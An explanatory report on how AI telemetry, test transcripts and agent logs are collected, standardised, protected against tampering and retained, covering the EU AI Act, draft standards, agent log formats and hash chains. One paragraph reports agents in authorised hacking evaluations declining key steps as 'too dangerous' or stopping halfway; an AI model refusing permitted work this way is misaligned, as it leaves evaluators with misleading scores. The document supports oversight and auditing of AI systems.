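# Governing the Data AI Systems Produce in Testing and Operation: Collection, Integrity, Access and Retention

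## What data AI systems produce and who holds it

An AI system produces records whenever someone tests or uses it. The company running a chatbot may store each question and reply, how long the reply took, and any warning from a safety filter. An agent, an AI system that works through a task on its own using tools such as a web browser or a command line, also produces records of every command it issued, what each command returned, and often the text in which the model worked out its next step. Engineers use these records to find faults, researchers use them to measure what a model can do, and courts and regulators want them as evidence. The records can also contain private conversations, company secrets and, after some tests, working instructions for doing harm. The rules for collecting, protecting, sharing and deleting them are spread across laws, technical standards, company policies and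 proposals, and many of the standards were still drafts in October 2026.

A small invented case makes the material concrete. An evaluator hands an agent a faulty program and asks for a repair. The agent makes eight tool calls, and the testing software writes one record for each:

1. The agent lists the files in the project.
2. It opens the file that contains the faulty function.
3. It runs the program's tests, and two fail.
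4. It searches the code for other places that use the function.
5. It edits the function.
6. It runs the tests again, and one still fails.
7. It corrects its edit.
8. It runs the tests a third time, and all pass.

Each record contains the time, the name of the tool, the command the agent sent and the result it got back. Deleting record 6 would make the first repair look sounder than it was, and keeping only the final result would hide that repair altogether.

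### Telemetry, test records and test material

Telemetry is the data a system emits automatically while it runs, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, timings, errors and safety flags. Engineers usually arrange it as a log, which records events in time order, or as a trace, which links all the steps that served one request.

Telemetry need not include the text of prompts or replies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification from an open-source project that defines common telemetry formats, still had the status "Development" in April 2026. It requires the type of operation and the name of the AI service. The recording software may give the name of a hosting platform, such as AWS Bedrock, rather than the model's developer. The specification recommends further fields, such as the model that answered and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the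 prompt and the reply. Recording the messages themselves is opt-in, and the specification warns that they are likely to contain personal data. A team that keeps the defaults would know that its agent called a model at 14:02 and received a reply of 180 tokens, but not what the reply contained.

Anyone who has to explain an accident needs detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that companies should by default store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it. These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompts, web pages and other outside text that the model read, its reasoning text, its actions, and metadata such as timestamps. The reasoning text may state a false assumption or a bad plan outright, but the paper cautions that it does not always match the process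 that produced the answer.

Besides text, a model produces activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates each token. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) places activations among the shortest-lived evidence, because they stay in the chips' memory only briefly and operators rarely save them.

A test record contains the settings of a test run, the transcript (the full text of the run), the scores and the logs of the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, part of the manual for its testing tool Inspect, describes the fields in an Inspect log file. The file records whether the run succeeded or broke off, the task and model, and the number of tokens used. For each question or task, it also records the input, the output, the target (the expected answer) and the score.

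Transcripts matter because scores alone can be misleading. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 40 hacking exercises ten times each (400 attempts) and got lower scores than expected. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents declining key steps, often as "too dangerous", or stopping halfway. Without the transcripts, readers could have attributed the low scores entirely to a lack of skill, when they were partly due to reluctance. Searching for words like "sorry" caught a few of these refusals but missed others, so a keyword summary would not have replaced the full text.

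Test material is the questions, tasks, answer keys and scoring code that the evaluator supplies. For the repair agent, it consists of the faulty program, the instruction and perhaps further tests that the agent never sees. Test material is in principle separate from test records, but Inspect writes the target into the record of every sample, so an evaluator who shares an unedited test record also shares the answer key.

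### What makes the data sensitive

The most familiar problem with the data AI systems produce is that it can include personal information. People type medical and financial details into chatbots, and an agent with access to someone's email reads messages from third parties who never agreed to this. Dubois and colleagues therefore include removing personal information among the steps for preparing logs for analysis. An AI system can also repeat confidential information from its input in its output. For this reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends that organisations generally classify outputs at the same level as inputs.

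Trade secrets appear in system prompts, in the code that connects a model to its tools, and in the customer's own documents. Reasoning text can reveal something about how the provider (the organisation that develops and supplies the model) trained it. Dangerous content arises mainly in testing. When an agent succeeds at a hacking exercise, the transcript shows how to carry out the attack. Tests also lose their value once the answers circulate.

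A record can matter as evidence even if it is of no commercial interest and exposes nobody. Record 6 is such a record, yet it would be the most important of the eight in a dispute over whether the agent's first repair worked. The party that holds a record may also be the one it embarrasses.

### Who holds what

This report refers repeatedly to six parties. The user gives the system a task. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the provider supplies the system or the model inside it. A cloud host rents out the machines. An external evaluator tests the model or examines its records from outside the provider, and a regulator enforces the law.

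| Party | Normally holds | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Own prompts and the replies; account settings; the permissions granted to an agent | Most logs; anything about the model's internals |
| Deployer | Prompts, system prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls and results | Model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), activations, training data |
| Provider | Weights and training data; requests and replies that pass through its service; safety flags; its own tests and answer keys | Events in the deployer's systems that never reach the model |
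| Cloud host | The disks that store other parties' records; its own logs of logins, traffic and machine use | Permission to read customers' files and, where customers keep the encryption keys, the means |
| External evaluator | Its own test material and the records of its own runs | Internals and the provider's internal results, unless the provider grants access |
| Regulator | What it can observe from outside, plus what it obtains by request or order | Most of the above until it asks |

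The normal arrangement has exceptions. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both provider and deployer, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights holds those weights.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, but cannot look inside the model. The provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to guess at causes by probing the system, so its conclusion is the least certain of the three. They treat this as a general pattern, which is persuasive, but they concede that real access is patchier. For example, an investigator might have the logs but not the system prompt.

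Several parties can hold records of the same event. When an agent calls an outside service, such as a flight-booking site, both the deployer and the service's operator can log the call. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the deployer's log is better for understanding how the service affected the agent, while the operator's log is better for understanding the effects of the service itself. Matching these records requires shared identifiers. Inspect saves the identifiers that model providers attach to requests and responses, so an evaluator who doubts a result can point the provider to the exact request.

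Terms for access to AI systems vary between sources. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" access to mean access to logs, prompts and tool calls but not to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for limited access to those internals, including activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with source code and training details. An offer of grey-box access therefore leaves it largely unclear which data is included until the parties list the files.

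### Four questions that pull against each other

Governing any of these data involves four questions: what to collect, whether others can trust them, who may see them, and how long the holder should keep them. Each question has sensible answers on its own, but a good answer to one tends to undermine the answer to another.

Suppose a programmer at a clinic uses the repair agent on the appointment software. While looking for the fault, the agent opens a file of patients' names and complaints and sends the text to the model. The next morning, a hundred appointments are missing. An investigator wants the full transcript because the cause may lie in any command the agent issued or any line it read, but keeping that transcript puts the patients' privacy at risk. If the clinic had logged only timings and token counts, the log would not expose the patients, but the cause would probably stay unknown.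 If the clinic removes the names before handing over the transcript, the investigator must trust that it removed nothing else. Deleting the transcript after thirty days protects the patients, but an investigation that starts on day forty can't use it.

Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise in which the incident report includes redacted logs and the company keeps the complete logs for a default period, extended if an investigation needs it. This is reasonable, but it leaves the complete logs with a company that may be at fault, and it does not cover customers whose contracts require the company to store no data.

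In their copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers asked for ChatGPT users' conversations. On May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, the software developer Simon Willison reported. These included temporary chats and business customers' outputs, which OpenAI had until then kept for 30 days. OpenAI offered to search the logs and produce only conversations that involved the plaintiffs, but on January 5, 2026, a district judge upheld a magistrate judge's orders to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. The sample came from the tens of billions that OpenAI retains in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the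 district judge found the magistrate judge had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered the production of another 88 million output logs.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

Basic cryptography helps determine whether others can trust a record and who can read it. A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "one still fails" to "none fails" in record 6 would produce a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. In the joint guidance, as published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025),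 the agencies advise anyone who downloads a dataset to check its hashes and discard whatever does not match.

A hash won't expose a change to record 6 if the person who altered the record can also replace the stored hash, so the hash has to be kept where that person can't change it. A changed hash also doesn't show whether the alteration was honest, because blacking out a patient's name changes a transcript's hash just as a forgery would.

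A digital signature links data to a signer, who computes it from the data using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those exact contents, but not that the contents are true, since an evaluator can also sign a false record. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations sign the original data and that whoever makes a later revision sign that revision. Inspect's feature for correcting scores falls short of this. It keeps the old score next to the new one, with an author and a reason, but the author's name is just text that the editor supplies.

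An encryption program uses a key to scramble data, and only someone with the right key can restore them. Whoever holds that key therefore controls who can read an encrypted transcript, wherever the file is stored.

### Laws, standards, codes and drafts

The documents that deal with these records differ greatly in force. A law binds everyone it covers, and authorities can punish a breach. The EU AI Act is a law and has been in force since August 2024, but its duty to build automatic logging into high-risk systems did not yet apply in October 2026. A formal standard is a technical document approved by the members of a recognised standards body. Companies may ignore it unless a law or a contract requires it, but they have a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Complying with a harmonised standard creates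 a presumption of compliance with the parts of the law that it covers. A voluntary code, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, commits only those who sign it.

An Internet-Draft has the least standing. It is a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless its authors update it. Submission does not imply IETF endorsement, even if a company announces that its product follows the draft.

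A standard passes through several stages, and the label on the document gives the stage away.

| Body | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (international) | Working draft, committee draft | Experts are still writing; anything may change |
| | Draft International Standard (DIS) | National members comment and vote; technical changes remain possible |
| | Final draft (FDIS) | Last vote; the technical content is settled |
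| | International Standard | Published |
| CEN and CENELEC (European) | prEN | Draft, open to public comment |
| | EN | Published, but not yet harmonised |
| | EN cited in the Official Journal | Harmonised; creates the presumption of compliance |
| IETF | Internet-Draft | Work in progress, even after a working group adopts it |
| | RFC | Published; some RFCs are standards, others only information or experiments |

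Industry specifications such as OpenTelemetry's fall outside this ladder and use their own labels. OpenTelemetry labels its AI fields "Development", and so asks makers of existing software to keep emitting the older version of those fields by default and to offer the newest one as an option. As a result, two products that both follow the specification can describe the same tool call in different terms.

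## What must be recorded and in what format

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is the main logging rule for AI systems in EU law. It covers only high-risk systems, which the Act sorts into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying people remotely by their faces. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and an AI system can count as high-risk if it is part of a product covered by one of them. Article 12 will apply to the Annex III group from December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026), and to the Annex I group from August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027). Some documents still give the August 2026 date.

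### The duty in Article 12

A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, so the provider has to build a system that can keep a log. Other articles govern how long companies must keep the logs, which is generally at least six months.

The log has to serve three purposes. A tool that ranks job applicants illustrates what each might involve:

- The log must help identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose. Relevant events might include a sudden drop in the scores of older applicants, or an employer's decision to use the tool for promotions as well.
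- It must support post-market monitoring, the provider's checks on a system that is already on sale. The provider might want error rates from all its customers.
- It must let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The employer might want to know how often its recruiters overruled the ranking.

Article 12 names none of these events, so the provider has to work them out from the purposes.

The article sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. If police use such a system to compare faces at a railway station with a watchlist, the log must record when each use began and ended, which watchlist the system searched, the camera image that led to any match, and the identities of the officers who verified the result. The log need not include images of faces the system failed to recognise, so an auditor with only the minimum log could look for false matches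 but not missed ones. The article also doesn't require the log to record the software version or how close the match was.

For every other high-risk system, Article 12 requires no particular field. It does not define an event or set rules for storing the text of inputs and outputs, clock precision, file format or protection against alteration. The level of traceability only has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". One provider of a ranking tool could log a time, an applicant number and a score while another stored every CV with the model's full reply, and both could claim to comply. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a rule that covers lifts as well as recruitment, but it gives a regulator little basis for objecting to a log that records too little. The article would not normally apply to the program-repairing agent, because repairing software is not an Annex III use.

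### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Standards bodies are filling the gap with two documents. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems of any kind, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that ties logging to the AI Act. According to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international committee works out the technical content, and the European committee refers to that content and adds an annex that maps it to the Act. That mapping allows a standard to create a presumption of compliance once the European Commission has cited it.

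CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) reproduces much of the draft that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. Under the draft, an organisation must consider risk when it chooses which events to detect, which of them count as relevant, and which relevant events to record. The organisation's technical documentation must explain and justify those choices. It must also cover any limits the organisation sets for privacy reasons, the accuracy of the timestamps, and what the system does if the log's memory fills up.

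The duty to justify is probably the most useful part of the draft for an auditor. An auditor who finds that the ranking tool never logged overruled rankings can ask the provider why. Under Article 12 alone, the provider could reply that nothing required it to log them.

The draft groups the triggers for logging into three categories. Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers signs of attack, unwanted bias and model drift (a gradual change in how well the model performs). Human oversight covers interventions by people. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the information the logs must capture. Most of it concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The rest is timestamps, component identifiers and, where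 privacy permits, user IDs.

That list suits conventional software better than agents. If an agent deletes a hundred appointments because it misread an instruction, every command may run without an error code. The provider would have to rely on other triggers, such as user requests, and on its own risk assessment to make sure the log contained the deletions.

The international draft does not require a specific file format either. An entry can contain a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level, and an annex gives an optional example of a data structure. Two companies could therefore both comply and still produce logs in incompatible formats.

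CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, follows the law more closely. Its clauses group events by the purposes in Article 12: hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer. For remote biometric identification, it covers each of the four mandatory items separately. It also sets requirements for storing logs, protecting them and continually reassessing which events to record. ISO/IEC 24970 is one of its normative references, so some or all of the international text is part of its requirements. A company that wants to follow the European standard will therefore need both documents.

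Neither document gave a company any presumption of compliance in October 2026. Smith reported on June 5 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, and there is no clear evidence that ISO has published it since. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's project page, still labels the European version "FprEN", a final draft. It calls the international text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", the form used for a published standard, but it already used that title in June. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated entry in a standards catalogue, also lists a final draft. It is safest to treat the standard as unpublished until ISO's catalogue lists it as published.

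prEN 18229-1 is further behind. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives May 28, 2026, as the date on which it went out for public comment, a stage called the Enquiry, and marks it "Not Harmonized". It may be able to skip a step. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track under which a positive Enquiry lets a draft go to publication without the usual formal vote. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a flaw that a national body points out during the Enquiry could remain in the published standard. The Commission must still review the result against the Act before citing it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

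### Formats for recording what an agent does

Engineers who need a file format now have to look outside these standards. OpenTelemetry's conventions, whose AI fields were still in development in April 2026, use separate records for a call to a model and a call to a tool. The record of a model call can include the model requested, the model that answered, the token counts, why the model stopped, and the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses among possible next words.

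The record of a tool call contains the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the type of any error. The tool's inputs and results, like the text of messages, are recorded only if that option is turned on.

Three proposals specific to agents are Internet-Drafts submitted by individuals. The IETF has endorsed none of them, though their headers can suggest otherwise. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) has the IETF's name and "Standards Track" at the top, but "Standards Track" is only the status Sharif hopes the draft will reach. The IETF's document tracker lists the March version as an individual draft with no publication stream.

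The current version of the logging format by Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, dated August 19, 2026, requires twelve fields in every record. Five identify the record, its time, the session, the agent and the agent's version. Three give the type of action, its details and its outcome. One rates how well other parties can verify the agent's identity, from L0 (no verification) to L4. Another shows whether the recording software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The last two point to the previous record, and one of them contains that record's hash, so that later changes can be detected. The format stores inputs and outputs only as hashes, to keep personal data out of the log.

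*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format that can hold the full text of an agent's conversation. It has entries for what the user wrote, what the model replied, each tool call and its result, system events and, where available, the reasoning text. The record of a session also includes the model version and can identify the exact state of the code the agent worked on. The February 2026 version of the document expired on August 29.

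Henk Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, also co-wrote the third proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), with Mirja Kuehlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson. It focuses less on file layout than on who should write which record and how to connect the records afterwards. The draft dates from May 2026 and expires on November 19.

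Sharif's draft and the one by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele both match their fields to legal requirements, and these mappings need checking. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) of the AI Act requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. Birkholz and colleagues quote the same paragraph as requiring "Precise timestamps for each usage session". Neither requirement appears there in the official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 12*. Article 12(3) does require start and end times, but only for remote biometric identification. Birkholz and colleagues also claim that all AI-specific frameworks require companies to record prompts and responses. From the AI Act, they cite the rule about inputs that produce a biometric match, which doesn't cover chatbots or coding agents.

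The survey of eleven frameworks is still a useful guide to other sources. For example, it cites ETSI TS 104 223, an AI security specification that the European telecoms standards body ETSI published in April 2025. The specification calls for a log of changes to system prompts, which an investigator would want if an agent's behaviour changed suddenly. The survey also cites ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within organisations, for its provision on event logs.

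### One record in each format

Record 6 of the repair agent's run, in which one test still fails, shows how much the choice of format matters. Written out in full, with invented values, it might contain:

- **Run and position:** run 0417, record 6, following record 5
- **Time:** October 5, 2026, 14:03:22 UTC, lasting 3.8 seconds
- **Software:** version 2.1.0 of the agent, and the exact version of the model
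- **Reasoning text:** "The edit should clear both failures. Run the tests again."
- **Tool:** command line
- **Command:** `pytest tests/test_invoice.py`
- **Result:** 11 tests passed and 1 failed; `test_rounding` expected 10.05 and got 10.04
- **Exit code:** 1, which this test program returns when a test fails

| Field | OpenTelemetry, default settings | Agent Audit Trail | Verifiable Agent Conversations | Inspect |
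|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run and position | Trace and parent identifiers | Session and previous record | Session and parent entry | Run identifier and order of events |
| Time | Start and end | Time; duration optional | Time | Start and end |
| Software | Model, in the linked record of the model call | Agent version; model optional | Agent and model versions | Model; version of the test code |
| Reasoning text | Missing | Optional hash | Full text, where available | Full text, where the provider returns it |
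| Tool | Name | Name | Name | Name |
| Command | Missing | Hash | Full text | Full text |
| Result | Missing | Hash | Full text | Full text |
| Exit code | Possibly an error type | No separate field | In the result, if the tool returns it | In the result, if the tool returns it |

The Agent Audit Trail also would probably not show in record 6 that a test had failed. It sets the outcome field to "success" when an action completes as intended and "failure" when an error prevents it from completing. The test program did complete, so record 6 would probably be marked "success", as would record 8, in which all the tests pass. The two results would have different hashes, but a reader without the original text could not tell which one included the failing test.

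Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture would split the same event across several records. An Interaction Record would contain the programmer's request to repair the code, and a Delegation Record would contain the permission that this request gave the agent. The test program would produce an Action Record of the command it received, which might differ from the command the agent claimed to have sent. If the programmer later allowed the agent to install new software, an Authorization Transition Record would contain that change. All four records would share an identifier.

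This would help establish whether the agent had permission to do what it did, which the table leaves out. Suppose the agent had deleted a file during the repair. The command and its result would prove the deletion, but an investigator would also need to know whether the programmer had approved it. The drawback is that every tool and outside service has to pass on the shared identifier to keep the chain unbroken.

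### What a test run must record

A log from a live system has to help explain what happened. A test record should also let someone else check the score and repeat the test, which requires recording settings that an ordinary transcript may leave out. The log format of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, has fields for most of these settings.

| What to record | Why it matters | Where Inspect puts it |
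|---|---|---|
| Model version | A provider can change the model behind a general name | Model requested, and the name returned with each response |
| Prompts | Different wording can change the score | All messages, including the system prompt |
| Tools | An agent with web access may find an answer that another has to work out | Tools offered in each model call, and every call made |
| Sampling settings | They affect how much replies vary between attempts | Generation settings |
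| Token budget | An agent that runs out of tokens may fail a task it could have finished | Limits, tokens used, and any limit that ended an attempt |
| Scorer version | A stricter scorer can lower the score of an unchanged model | Scorer's name and options, software versions, code version |
| Failed runs | Leaving them out can raise the score | Status of the run, and errors in individual attempts |

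Readers can judge how an evaluator treated crashes only if the test record includes the crashed attempts and their error messages. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40, fails 45 and crashes on the other 15. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the evaluator counts the crashes as failures, but 47 per cent (40 of 85) if the evaluator leaves them out. Either choice can be right, depending on what caused the crashes. A crash that the agent caused by deleting its own files is arguably a failure, whereas a network outage is not evidence about its ability. Inspect writes a new log file when an evaluator retries a broken run, so an evaluator who shares only the latest file can hide earlier problems without editing anything.

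The scorer is easy to overlook because it does not take part in the run. If the hidden tests used to score the repair agent contain a mistake, correct repairs will fail. An evaluator who later corrects the tests can apply them to the repaired code without rerunning the agent, but only if the record includes that code and not just a list of passes and failures.

Repeating a test exactly is often impossible. A model that runs on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt, even with identical settings, so another evaluator can check only whether many repeated runs give a score close to the original. The provider may also withdraw that version of the model, and evaluators can then check only the stored transcripts.

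The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the same problem in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, voluntary guidance released as an initial public draft in January 2026. It covers how to design a test, run it and report the results, and it encourages evaluators to share the details of how they ran the test along with the score. The guidance applies to any testing software and complements Inspect, which saves many of these details automatically. But Inspect cannot record a decision the evaluator made outside the software, such as trying five prompts and publishing the results for the best one, so the evaluator has to disclose that separately.

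### Full text or metadata only

The formats differ most on whether to store the text itself. The argument for storing it is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. The introduction to the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that what counts as relevant can change later. In record 6, the important detail is one line of output. In the case of the missing appointments, it might be a sentence in a file that the agent read an hour earlier. A company that stores only categories chosen beforehand may lack the details it needs to investigate a problem it did not expect.

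Metadata alone, such as timings, token counts and error types, can still reveal many everyday problems, such as a slow service, an agent stuck in a loop or a tool that keeps failing. It also exposes far less about users. A company cannot leak conversations it never stored, or hand them over in a lawsuit, as OpenAI had to do with its sample of 20 million. The ISO/IEC draft also notes that logging can reduce a system's performance, and logs from an agent that reads long documents or takes screenshots can soon fill a large amount of storage.

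Logging hashes instead of the text works only while someone keeps the original. Once every copy is deleted, an investigator cannot learn from the hash what the agent read or wrote. Hashes also protect short or predictable text poorly. If a log contains the hash of a patient's name, anyone with a list of the clinic's patients can hash each name and look for a match.

Another option is to log more when something goes wrong. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of recording events at a higher frequency during a cyberattack. This limits the volume of data, but it usually misses the cause of an incident, which comes before the alarm that triggers the fuller logging. Keeping the full text for a short time, and saving it if an alarm follows, would solve part of this problem, but would not help with damage that nobody notices for weeks.

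There is a strong case for recording the full text of tests. The evaluator usually writes the tasks, so the transcripts need not contain any outsider's private data. If a detail is missing from the record, the evaluator may have to repeat the whole run. When transcripts contain dangerous instructions or answer keys, restricting access to them is better than not recording them.

In ordinary use, what is recorded should depend on what the system can do. A chatbot that gives out a clinic's opening hours can cause little harm, so metadata will usually be enough. An agent that can change the appointment database needs a fuller log, though not necessarily a complete one. The clinic could store every command the agent sends to the database but leave out patients' descriptions of their symptoms. OpenTelemetry allows this because it has separate options for recording tool inputs and message text.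 The separation is imperfect, since a command to cancel an appointment may contain the patient's name.

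## How later changes to a record are detected

Someone with write access to the database can usually edit a log and replace any hash stored next to it. The methods in this section make a log tamper-evident, which means they let others detect a change but can't prevent it. The main difference between them is that some assume the company is honest and guard only against intruders, while others also detect changes made by the company itself. None of them can show that a record was true when the software wrote it.

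### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each record to all the records before it. The logging software computes

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

where r_i is record number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The starting value h0 is fixed, for example at 32 zero bytes. For the repair agent's eight records, the software computes h1 from record 1, h2 from h1 and record 2, and so on up to h8, which depends on every byte of all eight records.

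Suppose someone later replaces record 5, the agent's first edit, with a neater edit than the agent made, and leaves the stored hashes unchanged. An auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning and compares the results with the stored hashes. The values below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
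| 5 | a93f | 02d8 | No |
| 6 | 51b0 | e467 | No |
| 7 | d82a | 9b15 | No |
| 8 | 3f6c | c0fa | No |

Records 1 to 4 still match, so the auditor also learns that the mismatch starts at record 5. Deleting record 6 would break the chain from record 7 onwards, because the software computed h7 from h6.

The logging software and the auditor's software must hash exactly the same bytes, which is hard to get right. One format for agent logs, AIVS, originally joined its fields with colons, so the fields "a:b" and "c" produced the same text as "a" and "b:c". Two different records could therefore share a hash, and the format's author changed the method in April 2026. JSON, a common text format for data, causes another problem because many programs store its numbers in a form that cannot represent a time in nanoseconds exactly. Two correct programs may therefore hash slightly different times.

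A chain alone reveals a change only if the forger doesn't recompute the affected hashes. Anyone who can write to the store can change record 5 and recompute h5 to h8 in a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. Removing records from the end is even easier. If records 7 and 8 are deleted along with their hashes, the other six still form a valid chain that ends at h6. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), a logging format for devices without a network connection, includes this case in its published test data. When the last record is missing, the checking procedure still reports an intact chain unless the checker has a copy of the latest hash from outside the log.

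### Signatures, evolving keys and timestamps

The logging software can sign the latest hash, so that a forger who rewrites the chain also needs the private key. One signature on h8 covers all eight records. Signing every record separately is much slower. In Sparysh and Verteletskyi's tests on a workstation, it took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing when writing a record, and 116 to 168 times as long when checking one. They had an interest in this result because they designed their format to avoid signing each record, but a colleague's separate run agreed with it.

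Signatures don't reveal changes to a log if the person making them can use the signing key. An intruder who takes over the logging machine may find the key on it, and a company that owns the key can rewrite the log and sign it again at any time.

Keys that change with every record deal with the intruder. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap method for logs on a machine that an attacker may capture. In simplified form, the machine starts with a secret key K1, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The logging machine uses K1 to compute a tag for record 1 (a short value that only someone with the key can produce). It then hashes K1 to get K2, deletes K1, and uses K2 for record 2:

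```
tag_i   = MAC(K_i, h_i)
K_(i+1) = H(K_i)
```

MAC is the function that computes the tag. Hashing works in only one direction, so an intruder who arrives after record 6 finds K7 and can compute K8 and K9, but not K6 or any earlier key. He can write false records from then on, but he can't produce valid tags for altered versions of records 1 to 6. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity.

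Evolving keys also limit what an attacker can do by deleting records from the end of the log. If he deletes records 5 and 6, the next record needs a tag made with K5, which no longer exists on the machine, so he can only leave the log ending at record 4. That looks suspicious if the software always writes a closing record, or writes a record every minute even when nothing happens.

The method does not protect against tampering by the company that set it up, which could have kept the starting key, K1. Anyone who checks the tags also needs K1 and could use it to forge them. Public-key versions let anyone check the tags, but they take more computing time.

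A trusted timestamp comes from a party outside the company. Under RFC 3161, an IETF protocol from 2001, the company sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the log. If the token for h8 is dated 14:10 on October 5, the eight records must have existed by then, so a new version written in November can't be passed off as the original. But the token doesn't prove that this was the only version. A dishonest company could prepare two versions on October 5, get a token for each, and later present whichever suits it.

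The remedy is to give the latest hash to people who will compare it with the log they see later. An evaluator could email h8 to the provider and the regulator as soon as the run ends. Each has to keep only 32 bytes, and changing or removing any of the eight records will produce a chain that doesn't end in h8. This protects only records that existed when the hash was sent. A company that publishes its latest hash every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of its log undetected.

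Sparysh and Verteletskyi therefore require checking software to report three results separately: whether the records fit together, whether any are missing from the end, and whether the log existed at a given time. An auditor can check the first from the log alone, but needs a hash kept outside the log for the second and evidence from an outsider for the third. If the software reports only "chain intact", readers may assume that all three checks passed.

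### Merkle trees

A hash chain works poorly when an auditor should see only part of a log. To check record 6 against h8, the auditor needs h5 and the full text of records 6, 7 and 8. In a log with a million records, checking an early one could require giving the auditor almost all of them.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value is left, called the root. The formulas used in Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording website certificates, are:

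```
leaf(d)    = SHA-256(0x00 || d)
node(l, r) = SHA-256(0x01 || l || r)
```

Here d is a record, l and r are the two hashes below a node, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. The different first bytes keep anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. For the repair agent's log, the tree looks like this, with n56 standing for the node above records 5 and 6:

```
                root
            /          \
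       n1234            n5678
      /     \          /     \
    n12     n34      n56     n78
    / \     / \      / \     / \
   1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record belongs to the tree. For record 6, the proof consists of three hashes: the leaf hash of record 5, n78 and n1234. The auditor hashes record 6, combines the result with the hash of record 5 to get n56, combines that with n78 to get n5678, and combines n1234 with that to get the root. If this root matches the one the auditor already trusts, nobody has changed record 6 since that one was made. The auditor can check this without seeing the text of any other record.

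Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a tree of 1,048,576 records, the proof contains 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes with SHA-256.

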